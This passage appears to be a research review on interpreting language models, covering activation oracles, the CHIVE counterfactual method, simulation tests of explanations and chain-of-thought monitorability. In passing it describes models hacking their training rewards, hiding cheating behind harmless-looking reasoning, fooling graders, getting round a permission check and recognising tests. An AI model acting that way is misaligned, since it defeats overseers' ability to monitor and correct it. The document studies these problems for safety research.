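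Developers can reward truth separately. For the last 50 rounds of training, Bazzani and Mossing had a model reward claims that the passage supported and penalise those it contradicted, and the descriptions became substantially more accurate about the passage. When they did this throughout training, the verbalizer learned to write vague, hedged descriptions that were hard to fault. This reward depends on comparing claims with the passage, so it can't be used to directly check claims about what the model being described believes or intends.

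### Asking questions about activations

An activation oracle is a model that answers a researcher's questions about activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, make one by training a copy of the target to accept activations alongside ordinary text. The prompt might ask "Is this a positive sentiment?" after a row of question marks, one for each activation. After the second layer of the oracle, they add each of the target's activations to the oracle's own activation at the matching question mark:

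h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

Here h is the oracle's activation, v is the target's, and h′ is the activation the oracle continues with. The formula scales v to the same length as h, so activations of very different sizes have a similar effect.

The oracle trains on about a million examples of three kinds: questions about instructions the target had received, such as what tone to use; yes/no questions about a text; and requests for the words just before or after the activations. The right answer is known in each case, which makes this training stricter than training to rebuild an activation. But researchers mostly want to use oracles for questions whose answers nobody knows, and they have to assume that the skill carries over to those questions.

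Some evidence suggests that it does. One test used models trained to give hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals. Oracles also matched or beat the best other method of any kind on three of four auditing tasks.

An oracle could pass many tests by reconstructing the original text from the activations and answering from that text. To guard against this, Karvonen and colleagues trained target models on facts about invented people, such as a favourite food, then showed them only a person's name. The oracle's accuracy was about 14% for the open models, up from 5% before it was trained as an oracle, and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. Since the facts weren't in the prompt, the oracle must have got at least some of them from the activations.

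Oracles also give wrong answers confidently, and the question can suggest a false answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built their own oracles and found that rewording a question could change the scores by ten points. They therefore consider unprompted descriptions stronger evidence. An oracle asked whether the model has inferred that the user is Russian could guess yes, but the verbalizer mentioned Russian without being asked.

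In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) sampled ten answers from the oracle for each secret word and kept only the cases where at least eight agreed. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 94.3%, but fewer than a fifth of the cases remained. This filter also can't remove mistakes that the oracle makes every time.

### Tools that are themselves black boxes

Verbalizers and oracles are large language models, so people understand them no better than they understand the target model. Critics worry that using them replaces one black box with another. A verbalizer might make its own inferences from an activation and attribute them to the target, and researchers can't see which part of the activation led to a given sentence. A linear probe only computes a weighted sum, so it has much less capacity to add inferences of its own.

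Researchers don't need to understand how a tool produced a claim if they can check the claim in some other way. Simple tools need such checks too, since probes found sentiment even in random copies of BERT. In the Russian case, researchers used the descriptions to decide where to look, then found the evidence in the training data. In another case, Claude Opus 4.6 reported 491 as the result of a calculation even though a rigged tool had returned 492. The descriptions suggested that the model had already worked out 491 and used that answer, and a separate method for tracing computations supported this.

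Researchers can also change a model's activations and see whether its output changes as the description implies. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", descriptions of its activations at the line break mentioned "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited a description to be about a mouse, rebuilt activations from the original and edited descriptions, and added the difference to the model's activation. About half the time, the model then ended the second line with "mouse" or "house".

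These checks work best for claims with specific consequences. It is harder to check whether a model believes something. Anthropic reports that descriptions indicated Claude knew it was being tested on 26% of problems from a popular coding benchmark and in under 1% of real conversations. The rate also tended to fall when researchers made test prompts more realistic. But *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out that an activation that only registered whether a prompt looked artificial would produce the same pattern. To distinguish this from a belief about being tested, researchers would need cases where only one is present, such as an artificial-looking prompt that the model has good reason to think is real.

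## Explaining behaviour found in real conversations

In most of the experiments so far, researchers knew the cause of a model's behaviour because they had planted it. When a model does something strange in an ordinary conversation, nobody knows the cause in advance. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic method for investigating the cause, called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits). An AI agent edits the prompt in several ways and measures which edits make the behaviour more or less common.

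One of the behaviours they investigated was a mistake by Gemma 3 27B. The prompt asked Gemma to explain a 50-line animation script that contained this function:

```
function randomNum(max, min) {
  return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min;
}
```

`Math.random()` gives a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. For `randomNum(10, 2)`, the function multiplies that number by 10, rounds it down to a whole number from 0 to 9, and adds 2. The result is therefore between 2 and 11, but Gemma said it was between 2 and 9. CHIVE handles a case like this in four steps:

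1. **Sampling.** The researchers run the target model on thousands of prompts, mostly from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They record 30 responses to each prompt.
2. **Screening.** An investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and rates how unexpected the behaviour is. If the behaviour is odd enough and appears in at least 30% of responses, the investigator writes a yes/no question that identifies it. For `randomNum`, the question was whether a response puts the top of the range at or near `max`. The answer was yes for 26 of the 30 responses.
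3. **Investigation.** The investigator edits the prompt and collects 30 new responses. A separate model answers the same yes/no question about each of them, which gives the new rate. The investigator repeats this for 10 to 15 edits, then writes a report on the causes.
4. **Verification.** A judge model reads the experiments and scores how well they support the report. The researchers discard investigations with low scores.

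These are some of the results for `randomNum`:

| Edit to the prompt | Responses with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Parameters renamed "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Parameters renamed "multiplier" and "offset" | 10% |
| Parameters renamed "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Function shown without the rest of the script | 93% |
| Comment added to explain what each parameter does | 73% |
| Request to find bugs in the function | 43% |

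The parameter names seem to cause most of the errors. Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 responses with the neutral names "a" and "b", but still made it more than half the time with names that suggest the two ends of a range. The rest of the script made little difference.

### Why the reports aren't the answer key

The investigator's report on `randomNum` attributes the mistake to the parameter names, which fits the results. But it also lists as "refuted" the idea that Gemma avoided mentioning a bug in order to be helpful, because Gemma still made the mistake when asked to find bugs. That request halved the error rate, so "refuted" is too strong. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of the reports to be partly wrong or to miss important causes, and they never use the reports as the correct answers when scoring predictions.

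They use the measured rates instead. Even if the investigator has the wrong theory about an edit, the target's responses to that edit still show how the target behaves. A cheaper investigator can therefore also produce valid data, although a better one may find more interesting behaviours and test more ideas. An investigation with Opus costs between $1 and $2.

The researchers take up to four claims from each investigation. Each claim states that a particular edit changes how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They count a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. Renaming the parameters to "a" and "b" gives a true claim, because the rate fell by 83 points. Removing the rest of the script changed the rate by 6 points, so it would give a false claim. Editing the request to find bugs changed the rate by 44 points, so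 it would give neither.

Leaving out intermediate effects makes the labels less likely to be wrong by chance. If a model's true rate is 50%, the rate in a sample of 30 responses will typically be off by about 9 points, and the difference between two such samples by about 13. The false claims are also hard to dismiss at a glance, because the investigator thought each edit was worth trying.

Some measured changes still make poor questions. For example, a small change to a prompt might change a story's heroine from Sarah to Anna for no reason anyone could state. The researchers therefore kept only claims with a concrete mechanism, an edit that changed one thing, and a result that another agent could reproduce. For Gemma, applying these requirements and balancing the number of true and false claims reduced the set from 4,433 claims to 1,294. The researchers repeated their main tests without these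 filters and reached the same conclusions.

CHIVE also finds unfaithful chains of thought in prompts without planted cues. In one case, Qwen3-8B, with reasoning turned on, had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and its reasoning described the show as a big hit. But the show was also first on the list, and when the investigator moved it to the end, Qwen chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

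In another case, a user asked for an alternate history and described Woodrow Wilson as a fascist dictator. Qwen wrote about a peace-seeking Wilson in 29 of 30 responses. In 27 of them, it planned the timeline in its chain of thought but never mentioned how it would portray him. Replacing his name with an invented one reduced the peace-seeking portrayals to 3 of 30, so Qwen's knowledge of the real Wilson had probably outweighed the user's description. The chains of thought contained no false reason, but someone reading them still couldn't have predicted how Qwen would portray Wilson.

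### Tools that read activations

In their first experiment, Karvonen and colleagues tested whether a listener predicts these results better with access to the target's activations. The listener, usually Claude Opus 4.8, reads the conversation and a claim, then gives the probability that the claim is true. In some runs it can also consult one of three tools up to five times. Two are the activation oracles and natural language autoencoders described in the last section. The third, a sparse autoencoder, breaks an activation into a few features, each with a short description.

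All three had helped auditors find secrets or motives that researchers had trained into a model. The people running this test had also helped create the oracles and the natural language autoencoders, so they had no obvious reason to want these two methods to fail.

They score the listener by AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. These are the results for the 1,294 claims about Gemma, with three different models as the listener:

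| What the listener had | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any listener's score, and two made Gemini's much worse. The result was the same when Qwen3-8B was the target, with or without its reasoning turned on. Allowing between two and ten tool calls, or showing more or fewer activations per call, changed Opus's score by between −0.012 and +0.004. In case Opus had been choosing the wrong tokens, the researchers gave it the autoencoder's description of every token in short transcripts, but this didn't help. Training new oracles on data similar to what Bauer and colleagues had used didn't help either, and neither did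 leaving Claude Fable 5 to improve the prompts and settings overnight.

At 0.81, the listener appeared to have plenty of room to improve. But nobody knows how much a tool could help, because some of these results may be impossible to predict without running the edit.

### Why the tools didn't help

Each tool changed Opus's yes/no answer on 8% to 16% of the claims, usually from "this edit matters" to "this edit doesn't matter". With the natural language autoencoder, accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false claims, so the two changes roughly cancelled out.

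Two of the paper's examples suggest how this happens. In one, Gemma was asked for a small model to build a chatbot with and recommended MiniLM, which can't generate text. The proposed edit added a reminder that the chatbot must reply in natural language. The descriptions of Gemma's activations contained nothing about the difference between models that can generate text and models that can't. Opus correctly concluded that the reminder would have no effect.

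In the other case, Gemma had to write an introduction for a tabloid story titled "Gilligans Island Star Gave The Crew More Than Expected", and it wrote about the actor's secret charity work. The proposed edit replaced "Crew" with "Fans". Nothing in the descriptions suggested that the word "Crew" mattered, so Opus again concluded that the edit would have no effect. This time it was wrong, because the charity story disappeared. In both cases, Opus treated the lack of a mentioned cause as evidence that the edit would change nothing, although the descriptions rarely mention causes even when they exist.

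Karvonen and colleagues took 479 claims where editing the prompt did change Gemma's behaviour, and had a model search the autoencoder's descriptions for any explicit statement that the edited part of the prompt caused the behaviour. It found one for only 3 claims (0.6%). Searching the descriptions of every token, including those Opus hadn't chosen to read, raised this to 1.2%.

Vaguer clues were more common. The descriptions contained some support for the causal link for 47% of the true claims, but also for 30% of the false ones. Adding these clues to the predictions Opus made from the transcript improved their AUROC by only 0.001, so Opus could already infer from the conversation whatever the clues conveyed.

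This helps explain why the same tools did better on models with planted secrets. If researchers have trained a model to hide a word, an auditor can look for a concept that is active inside the model but absent from the prompt. In an ordinary conversation, the cause of the behaviour is usually in the prompt. The tools describe both the cause and the behaviour, but the listener can already see these and needs to know how they are connected. Denamganaï points out that a tool for reading activations can outperform someone reading the transcript only on questions that the transcript leaves open. How the cause and the behaviour are connected is one of those questions, but the tools rarely answered it.

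Activations may not contain this information, in which case researchers would have to study the weights or trace the computation to find it. Or the information may be there, but extracting it may take a better tool. Karvonen and colleagues can't tell which from this experiment. They also let the listener read activations but not change them, because changing an activation is close to running the experiment whose result the listener has to predict.

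One defence of the tools is that they suggest ideas for researchers to test, even if they can't show which idea is right. Karvonen and colleagues examined four cases in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used a natural language autoencoder to find the cause of a behaviour, including the one where Claude answered English prompts in Russian. Karvonen's team described each behaviour, but not its cause, to two older Claude models and asked for five guesses at the cause. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. For the Russian answers, Claude Opus 4.1's first guess was faulty training data in 9 of 10 attempts.

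That weakens the defence, though the researchers knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions and may have unintentionally included helpful details. Auditors who have to scan thousands of transcripts may also still benefit from a tool that flags unusual ones, since they don't yet have a particular behaviour to make guesses about.

### What the result means for system cards

A system card is a report on a model's safety tests that the developer publishes with the model. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, from September 2025, included evidence from inside the network for the first time, and later cards have done the same. In a blog post about CHIVE, Karvonen and colleagues conclude that their result neither supports nor refutes this evidence.

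The tests on the CHIVE data don't refute the use of interpretability tools in system cards. They could only cover questions that can be answered by running the model, while system cards mostly use the tools on questions that nobody can answer that way. Most behaviours in the CHIVE data are also simple, like a coding mistake or an odd choice in a short story, while a system card might examine a model that wrote code to fool its grader. A model may represent such elaborate behaviour more clearly, which would make it easier to read from activations. System cards also often claim that a model knew or believed something, for example that its way around a permission check was legitimate. A tool might detect such a belief even if it can't show what caused the action.

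But a claim about a belief often implies a prediction. People find it reassuring that the model thought its workaround was legitimate because this suggests it would not have used the workaround otherwise. The tools failed to improve predictions of this kind. Karvonen and colleagues also point out that most case studies in system cards don't report what someone could have concluded from the transcript alone, so readers can't tell how much the tool added. They recommend treating claims about causes as suggestive until someone confirms them with an experiment.

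In a comment on the forum version of *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, one of the researchers says he thought the tools could plausibly have helped here, and that he now trusts them less. One of his examples is the list of shows, where it isn't obvious to a reader that the order determines the model's choice. A tool could have shown that "first in the list" was unusually prominent inside the model.

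He never thought the tools would help most here, though. He expects more from them when experiments on the prompt are impractical. Suppose a model avoids seriously harming someone only because it suspects a test. To check this by changing the prompt, researchers would need a scenario that gives the model a chance to kill someone and still looks real, which is very hard to write. His other example is a model that knowingly gives answers with flaws too subtle for people to notice. It is reasonable to hope for more from the tools in these cases, but a wrong reading would also be hard to catch, so their record on questions with known answers still matters.

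### Training a model to predict the effect of an edit

The second experiment used claims from CHIVE as training data. Each example continues one of the target's own conversations. After the target's response, a new message describes the behaviour and a possible edit to the prompt, and asks whether the edit would change how often the behaviour occurs. The target learns to answer "Yes" or "No".

Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B were each trained on roughly 40,000 claims, half of them true. Opus ran the investigations for Qwen3-8B, so that model might simply have learned a stronger model's judgement. Qwen3.5-397B, which is about 50 times larger, investigated itself.

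Training made both models much better at judging claims from investigations they hadn't trained on, both for new WildChat conversations and for conversations from PETRI, a tool in which one model puts another through staged scenarios to look for bad behaviour. On every set, the trained models scored within 0.03 AUROC of Opus 4.8, which read the same transcripts but had no special training. When the researchers restored the claims they had filtered out, the smaller model scored 0.015 higher than Opus and the larger one 0.033 higher. Most of this lead came from claims with a vague mechanism, where experience of how this particular model tends to behave is more useful than general reasoning about the prompt.

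The researchers then tested the models on planted cues, which had played no part in the training. In one test, a user describes a conflict and gives an opinion about who was in the wrong. The other uses exam questions with cues from Hase and Potts, such as the professor's endorsement. The target's answer always agrees with the cue, and the target must say whether it would change if the cue were removed. It would change in half the cases, so guessing gets 50%. The accuracies below follow from the error rates that Karvonen and colleagues report:

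| Target model | Cue | Before training | After training | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | User's opinion | 50% | 86.5% | 77.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | Cues in exam questions | 50% | 65% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | User's opinion | 50% | 55.5% | 64.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Cues in exam questions | 59% | 72% | 79.5% |

Before training, Qwen3-8B almost always reported that its answer would change, while the larger model almost never did. After training, Qwen3-8B reported 82% of the cases where the user's opinion had changed its answer, with false alarms in only 9% of the others. The larger model still reported just 11% of the cases where its answer had changed, though it raised no false alarms. Its AUROC suggests that it could distinguish the two kinds of case much better than its yes/no answers show.

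Opus's task was somewhat easier on the exam questions because, when a cue made no difference, the target had usually known the right answer. A listener who also knew the answer could therefore guess that the cue hadn't mattered.

The transfer to planted cues is notable because Hase and Potts found no transfer between cues and their more general questions. However, this task was easier in one respect, because the question includes the change to the prompt.

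### Self-knowledge or experience?

Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether this skill depends on privileged access. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same 23,944 claims about Qwen, then trained both on an equal number of claims about Llama. Neither model predicted itself better than the other predicted it.

Li and colleagues had found an advantage with the same two models when testing the effect of removing hints. Karvonen and colleagues aren't sure why the results differ. One of their suggestions is that a model has to learn its general habits before any private information can improve its predictions. This happens quickly with hints, which involve few habits, but behaviour in real conversations is so varied that 24,000 claims may not be enough.

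*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) uses a related method to train Qwen3.6-27B to play a second role, called the observer, which answers questions about the model's behaviour in its usual role as assistant. The final stage of training included claims produced with CHIVE. On tests such as spotting sycophancy or false claims to have run code, the observer's average AUROC was 0.907, compared with 0.684 and 0.647 for two larger models trained on the same data about Qwen.

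This result is less decisive than it looks. An outside model with no such training scored 0.828 from reading the transcripts alone, so the two trained outsiders are a poor measure of how well an outsider can do. The CHIVE claims also can't have added much to the observer's score, because the observer had already reached 0.904 after training only on other kinds of question.

Teaching a model to predict itself might change the behaviour it is learning to predict, as with Counterfactual Simulation Training. Karvonen and colleagues trained another version of Qwen3-8B with a penalty for departing from the original model's responses in ordinary chat. The new version's behaviour barely changed, and its predictions were about as good as before. A developer could therefore add this skill at the end of training with little effect on how the model responds to users. Some change may also be harmless,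 since *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports that a model trained on fixed records of its old behaviour can end up describing its new behaviour better than its old behaviour.

### From predicting to explaining

Predicting the effect of a named edit has little practical use, since anyone with the model could run the edit. People usually want to ask a model why it did something and learn of a cause they hadn't thought of. In the third experiment, the researchers trained the same two models to give such explanations by having them imitate the investigator's reports, written in the first person. A report describes the behaviour, lists its causes with the experiments that support each one, lists the ideas that failed, and ends with a summary.

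The results were much weaker. On the planted cues, an explanation counted as correct if it named the cue as a cause when the cue had changed the answer and didn't name it otherwise. The larger model improved from 59% to 68%, slightly better than Opus at 64%. Qwen3-8B didn't improve at all. Before training, it had almost never named the user's opinion as a cause. Afterwards it did so in 84% of the cases where the opinion had mattered and in 82% of those where it hadn't, so it had barely learned to distinguish them. The version of Qwen3-8B trained to answer yes or no had learned to make this distinction from the same set of investigations.

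Karvonen and colleagues also ran a simulation test on new conversations. Five listener models, ranging from Gemma 3 12B to Opus 4.8, judged claims with and without the target's explanation. Before training, the explanations didn't improve any listener's accuracy. After training, they helped the weaker listeners, such as the Gemma models, but made the stronger ones less accurate.

The trained explanations were specific and confident but often wrong. If a listener who follows them gets 70% of the claims right, they help a weak listener that would have got 60% right by reading the transcript, but hurt a strong one that would have got 80%. The strong listener is also better at working out what an explanation implies about a particular edit, so a precise but false statement can mislead it more. A developer who tested the explanations only on a weak listener would conclude that training had made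 them more informative, and might then give them to people who understood the model better without them.

Untrained explanations helped listeners in Mayne and colleagues' tests, probably because most of those tests used simple records. The CHIVE conversations are long and messy, and the researchers picked them because the model had done something surprising.

Explaining might be harder to learn than predicting for several reasons. When a question describes an edit, the model only has to judge whether the edited part of the prompt matters. To explain itself, it has to find the part that matters in the whole conversation, and its explanation has to hold for edits nobody has mentioned yet. The reports may also be bad examples to imitate. They are full of measured results, such as Gemma getting the range right about 97% of the time with neutral names. The investigator ran experiments to get these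 figures, but a model that learns to write such reports has to produce figures without running anything, which may teach it to make up precise evidence. Training on a short paragraph about the cause instead of the full report worked about as well.

Unlike this training, Counterfactual Simulation Training selects for explanations that are useful to a listener. Researchers could use the CHIVE data to apply it to causes that nobody planted.

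The trained models may also have learned more than these tests detect. When a conversation has several plausible causes, an explanation can correctly identify one of them but give no information about the edit in the question. Karvonen and colleagues therefore looked separately at behaviours with a single clear trigger, such as a particular phrase. After training, both models named the trigger more often. But the same pipeline wrote both the reports the models learned to imitate and the answers used to grade them, so the researchers consider this result preliminary.

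## How an explanation can pass the test and still mislead

A simulation score is an average over the counterfactual inputs that researchers chose. An explanation can score well and still mislead readers about a kind of input that was rare in the test or missing from it.

### Cases that are rare or impossible to stage

Suppose an explanation is right about a model's ordinary conversations but wrong about one kind that comes up once in 10,000. If researchers test 1,000 conversations picked at random, the chance that none of them is of this kind is

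(1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.90

If the sample does include one, a wrong prediction there lowers the listener's accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point, too little to notice. Even a listener that got all 1,000 predictions right could be wrong about up to 3 conversations in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence. For a model that has a million conversations a day, that is up to 3,000 wrong predictions daily.

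Researchers therefore choose many of their inputs deliberately, by planting cues or searching for surprising behaviour, but this covers only the cases they think of. Hase and Potts describe their cues as somewhat artificial, and more useful for studying faithfulness than for measuring how well monitoring works. Neither the cues nor their more general questions correspond to a particular danger, and Hase and Potts would like tests built around realistic threats.

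In *Using an LLM to explain itself, and the limitations of such methods*, Africa (2026) argues that faithfulness depends on both the method and its training data, so a method can be faithful for one kind of behaviour and not for another. Developers can automatically generate plenty of examples of coding or everyday requests, and an explainer trained on them will probably do well on similar requests. Rich examples of deception are much harder to produce. The evidence that explainers help with deception comes mostly from models with planted secrets and from reports that auditors found the tools useful, which Africa considers circular or anecdotal.

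Researchers can estimate how far a score carries over by testing on kinds of input they left out of training. The estimate depends heavily on which kinds they leave out. Counterfactual Simulation Training on cues carried over well to new cues that recommended an answer, but not to general questions. One good result on an omitted kind of input is therefore weak evidence about a situation that nobody can safely stage, such as a model with a real chance to do serious harm. Consistently good results across many omitted kinds, including some with higher stakes than anything in training, would be better evidence, but applying them to such a situation would still be extrapolation.

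### When the model recognises a test

If a model can detect that it is being tested, its explanations may be more accurate in tests than in ordinary use. Adding more test inputs can't rule this out, because the model is being tested on those too.

An explanation can pass the test and still mislead without any plan to deceive. Qwen3-235B's explanations became more accurate when Hase and Potts described the simulation test in its prompt. Measuring faithfulness only with that prompt would overestimate how much the model's explanations reveal to ordinary users.

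Current evidence supports the first half of the worry, that models notice tests. OpenAI uses the word "metagaming" for a model's reasoning about feedback or oversight that goes beyond the scenario it has been given. It saw this reasoning increase across alignment tests, capability tests and games. HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの安全性測定方法を解説*, a Japanese summary of OpenAI's measurements, reports that on every measure shown, newer and stronger models were more aware of being evaluated. The activation descriptions discussed earlier indicated awareness of testing far more often on a coding benchmark than in real conversations, although they may only reflect how artificial the prompts looked.

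None of these results compares how accurate a model's explanations are when it suspects a test and when it doesn't. OpenAI says metagaming isn't harmful in itself, but studies it because a model would need this kind of reasoning to get around monitoring, and because the reasoning may not stay visible in the chain of thought. If a new model mentioned testing less often, a developer couldn't tell whether it was thinking about tests less or just writing about them less.

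In September 2026, OpenAI published early guidelines for reinforcement learning in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case, as used in aviation and nuclear power, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines include tracking whether models recognise that they are being tested and setting specific blocking thresholds for this.

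For simulation tests, a partial remedy is to score explanations that the model wrote during ordinary use. Researchers can take a logged conversation with its chain of thought, have a listener predict the effect of edits to the prompt, and only then run the edited prompts. The edited prompts may be recognizable as tests, but the explanation was written before any test began. If explanations from logs score lower than explanations from staged prompts of similar difficulty, the difference is a rough measure of how much staged tests inflate scores. The method suits chains of thought better than post hoc explanations, because asking for an explanation may itself signal a test. It also can't cover situations that haven't yet appeared in the logs.

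### Should developers train the reasoning text?

A logged chain of thought is useful partly because the model didn't write it to satisfy a reader. To preserve this, many safety researchers object to training that rewards a chain of thought for its content.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) give the fullest version of their case in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. When developers train a reasoning model by reinforcement learning, the reward mostly depends on the final answer. Training therefore shapes the chain of thought, like the activations, mainly through its contribution to that answer. As a result, the chain of thought may contain things that the model has learned to keep out of its answers, such as an intention to cheat. Models that exploited flaws in their training tasks have written "Let's hack" in their reasoning.

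The design of language models also helps, because information passes only from earlier layers to later ones while a model computes a token. To feed a late result back into an early layer, the model has to output it as text and process that text as input. A long series of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the chain of thought, which serves as working memory. Korbak and colleagues distinguish this necessity from a tendency to reason in text on easier tasks, which could disappear more easily. They concede that necessity guarantees only that some of the reasoning appears in the text, so the incriminating part could still be missing.

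If developers reward the text directly, training favors whatever text earns the reward, whether or not the model uses that reasoning. This happened in the earlier experiment where a monitor's verdict on the chain of thought counted towards the reward, and models kept cheating while writing harmless-looking reasoning. OpenAI's guidelines reflect this concern. According to the Indian Express, they tell developers not to let automated graders see a model's step-by-step reasoning.

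Small amounts of such pressure may do little damage. OpenAI found that graders had accidentally seen chains of thought while it was training several released models. It found no clear drop in how well people can detect misbehaviour from the reasoning, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. The incident is better evidence about limited accidents than about sustained, deliberate training.

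Hase and Potts start from the fact that people and automated monitors already rely on chains of thought that often leave out what influenced the answer. Leaving the chains of thought as they are would not fix this.

Counterfactual Simulation Training also rewards the model for reporting an influence and doesn't penalise it for having been influenced, whereas a monitor that penalises bad intentions gives the model an incentive to hide them. The training usually changed task accuracy by no more than one or two percentage points. In one experiment, gpt-oss-120b's accuracy on a set of harder science and technical questions went from 90.2% to 90.1%, while the G-mean on questions with cues rose from 61% to 84%.

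The two sides disagree more about how far past experiments apply than about what those experiments found. The experiment with the monitor is strong evidence against rewarding reasoning for looking good, and weaker evidence against rewarding it for being predictive. But a simulation reward can only encourage admissions about influences that researchers test. Training might also lead a model to treat its chain of thought as text for an audience, and to reveal less about everything the reward doesn't cover. Researchers could check this by training a model to report the cues that influence it, then measuring whether a monitor still catches kinds of cheating that never appeared in the training.

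It also matters whether the effect survives later training. Hase and Potts didn't combine their method with training for correct answers. Turpin, Arditi and colleagues found that models that had learned to report the influence of cues kept reporting it during reinforcement learning with a faulty reward. This is encouraging, but hiding the influence wouldn't have increased their reward.

Korbak and colleagues think it plausible, though far from clear, that some training on the reasoning itself could make models considerably safer. They say developers might accept a small loss of monitorability in exchange for a dramatic improvement in alignment, but that nobody knows how much pressure on the reasoning is too much.

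A model's chain of thought may become harder to monitor even if developers leave the text alone. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) examines two indirect signs that a model is hard to monitor: how well it reasons without writing anything down, and how well it can control what its chain of thought contains. Better pretraining and some architecture changes improved reasoning without writing, while reinforcement learning and training on model-written text could increase control over the chain of thought. The team calls these measures imperfect but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they get more capable.

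This weakens the case for waiting, since the untouched text may lose its value anyway. It also weakens the case for training, because a model with more control over its reasoning text can more easily produce the admissions that training rewards, even when they don't reflect how it decided.

### Does a separate explanation avoid the conflict?

A natural compromise is to train only a post hoc explanation, not the chain of thought. Graders then don't have to see the reasoning, and training on the reward can still polish the explanation.

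The same weights produce both the explanation and the chain of thought, so training one can affect the other. Korbak and colleagues point out that rewarding a model's final outputs for looking good can change its chain of thought even if no grader reads it. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) also lists these shared weights as a threat to monitorability, citing work by Drori and colleagues. Rewarding accurate explanations should be less harmful than rewarding attractive answers, and might even make the chain of thought more candid, but either way the chain of thought would no longer be free of training pressure.

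Training a copy of the model to write the explanations removes this route, since the original's weights don't change. Developers would need to update the copy whenever they changed the original, or it would be explaining an older model. If they kept retraining the original until the copy's explanations showed no cheating, they could also gradually select for a model whose cheating the explanations miss. Korbak and colleagues warn that this can happen with chains of thought, when a developer finds cheating by reading them, fixes the training task and repeats the process over many runs.

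Africa raises a further problem, which also applies to copies. A chain of thought arises naturally because writing it helps the model reach the answer. An explanation written afterwards doesn't help the model do this, so its content depends entirely on whatever signal trained the explainer. An explainer made from the target also shares its representations and training data, so it isn't an independent auditor and may have the same blind spots. Africa still sees a benefit in having both the chain of thought and the explanation, since a disagreement between them can alert people to a problem that neither would reveal alone.

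On balance, training a copy of the model on simulation tests avoids most of the conflict over chains of thought. The training puts pressure on the explanation instead, and the main risk is that the explainer learns to tailor its explanations to its listener.

### Wording that works for one listener

A language model can use a word in a sense that no person would. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) taught a small model, Gemma-3-4B, an invented word that made it answer in a single sentence. When they asked Gemma for synonyms of the word, its answers included "lack".

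That looked like a mistake, so Hewitt and colleagues tested it by adding "Give me a lack answer" to ordinary questions. Gemma's replies shrank from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Asked for a tiramisu recipe, it replied with little more than "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The median reply from a different, larger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, also fell, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call words like "lack" "machine-only synonyms".

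An explanation could pass a simulation test in the same way. If an explainer wrote that the target "gives lack answers" to some kinds of question, a model listener might correctly predict short replies, while a person would probably expect the replies to be missing something. This can happen without anyone intending it, because training that rewards the explainer whenever the listener predicts correctly will reinforce any wording that leads to correct predictions.

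The usual first safeguard is to test explanations on a listener that took no part in the training. This isn't always enough. In the Gemini result, a second model had the same odd reaction. Both models come from Google, so a listener from another developer would be a stricter check. Even then, models from different developers may share many such associations if they were trained on much the same text.

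Another safeguard is to have a separate model paraphrase each explanation before the listener reads it. If the score drops, the explanation depended on its exact phrasing. This would catch a code hidden in punctuation or word order. It might not catch "lack", because a paraphraser could replace it with "absence", which Gemma also listed as a synonym of the invented word. Paraphrasing also leaves false statements in place, and a listener that has trained with the explainer can learn to use them, as the implausible autoencoder text showed.

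Some training methods make this problem less likely. The rewriter's script in Counterfactual Simulation Training helps here because people and machines will understand its plain English in the same way, although the script was also a reason to doubt how much the model had learned about itself. Pure reinforcement learning carries more risk because it searches more freely for whatever wording scores well.

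Only tests on people can conclusively show that an explanation works for people. These tests are too expensive to use throughout training, but developers could run one at the end on a small random sample of explanations. If the explanations improved the model listeners' predictions much more than people's, that would be a warning that the score no longer measures what the developers want.

### New words for a model's concepts

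"Lack" is an existing word with an unfamiliar meaning. A model may also use distinctions that people have no word for. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the insides of neural networks, counts a pattern as a concept if the network reuses it as a coherent unit of information, whether or not people could describe it. It adds that most research has looked at concepts people readily understand, and that the others remain underexplored.

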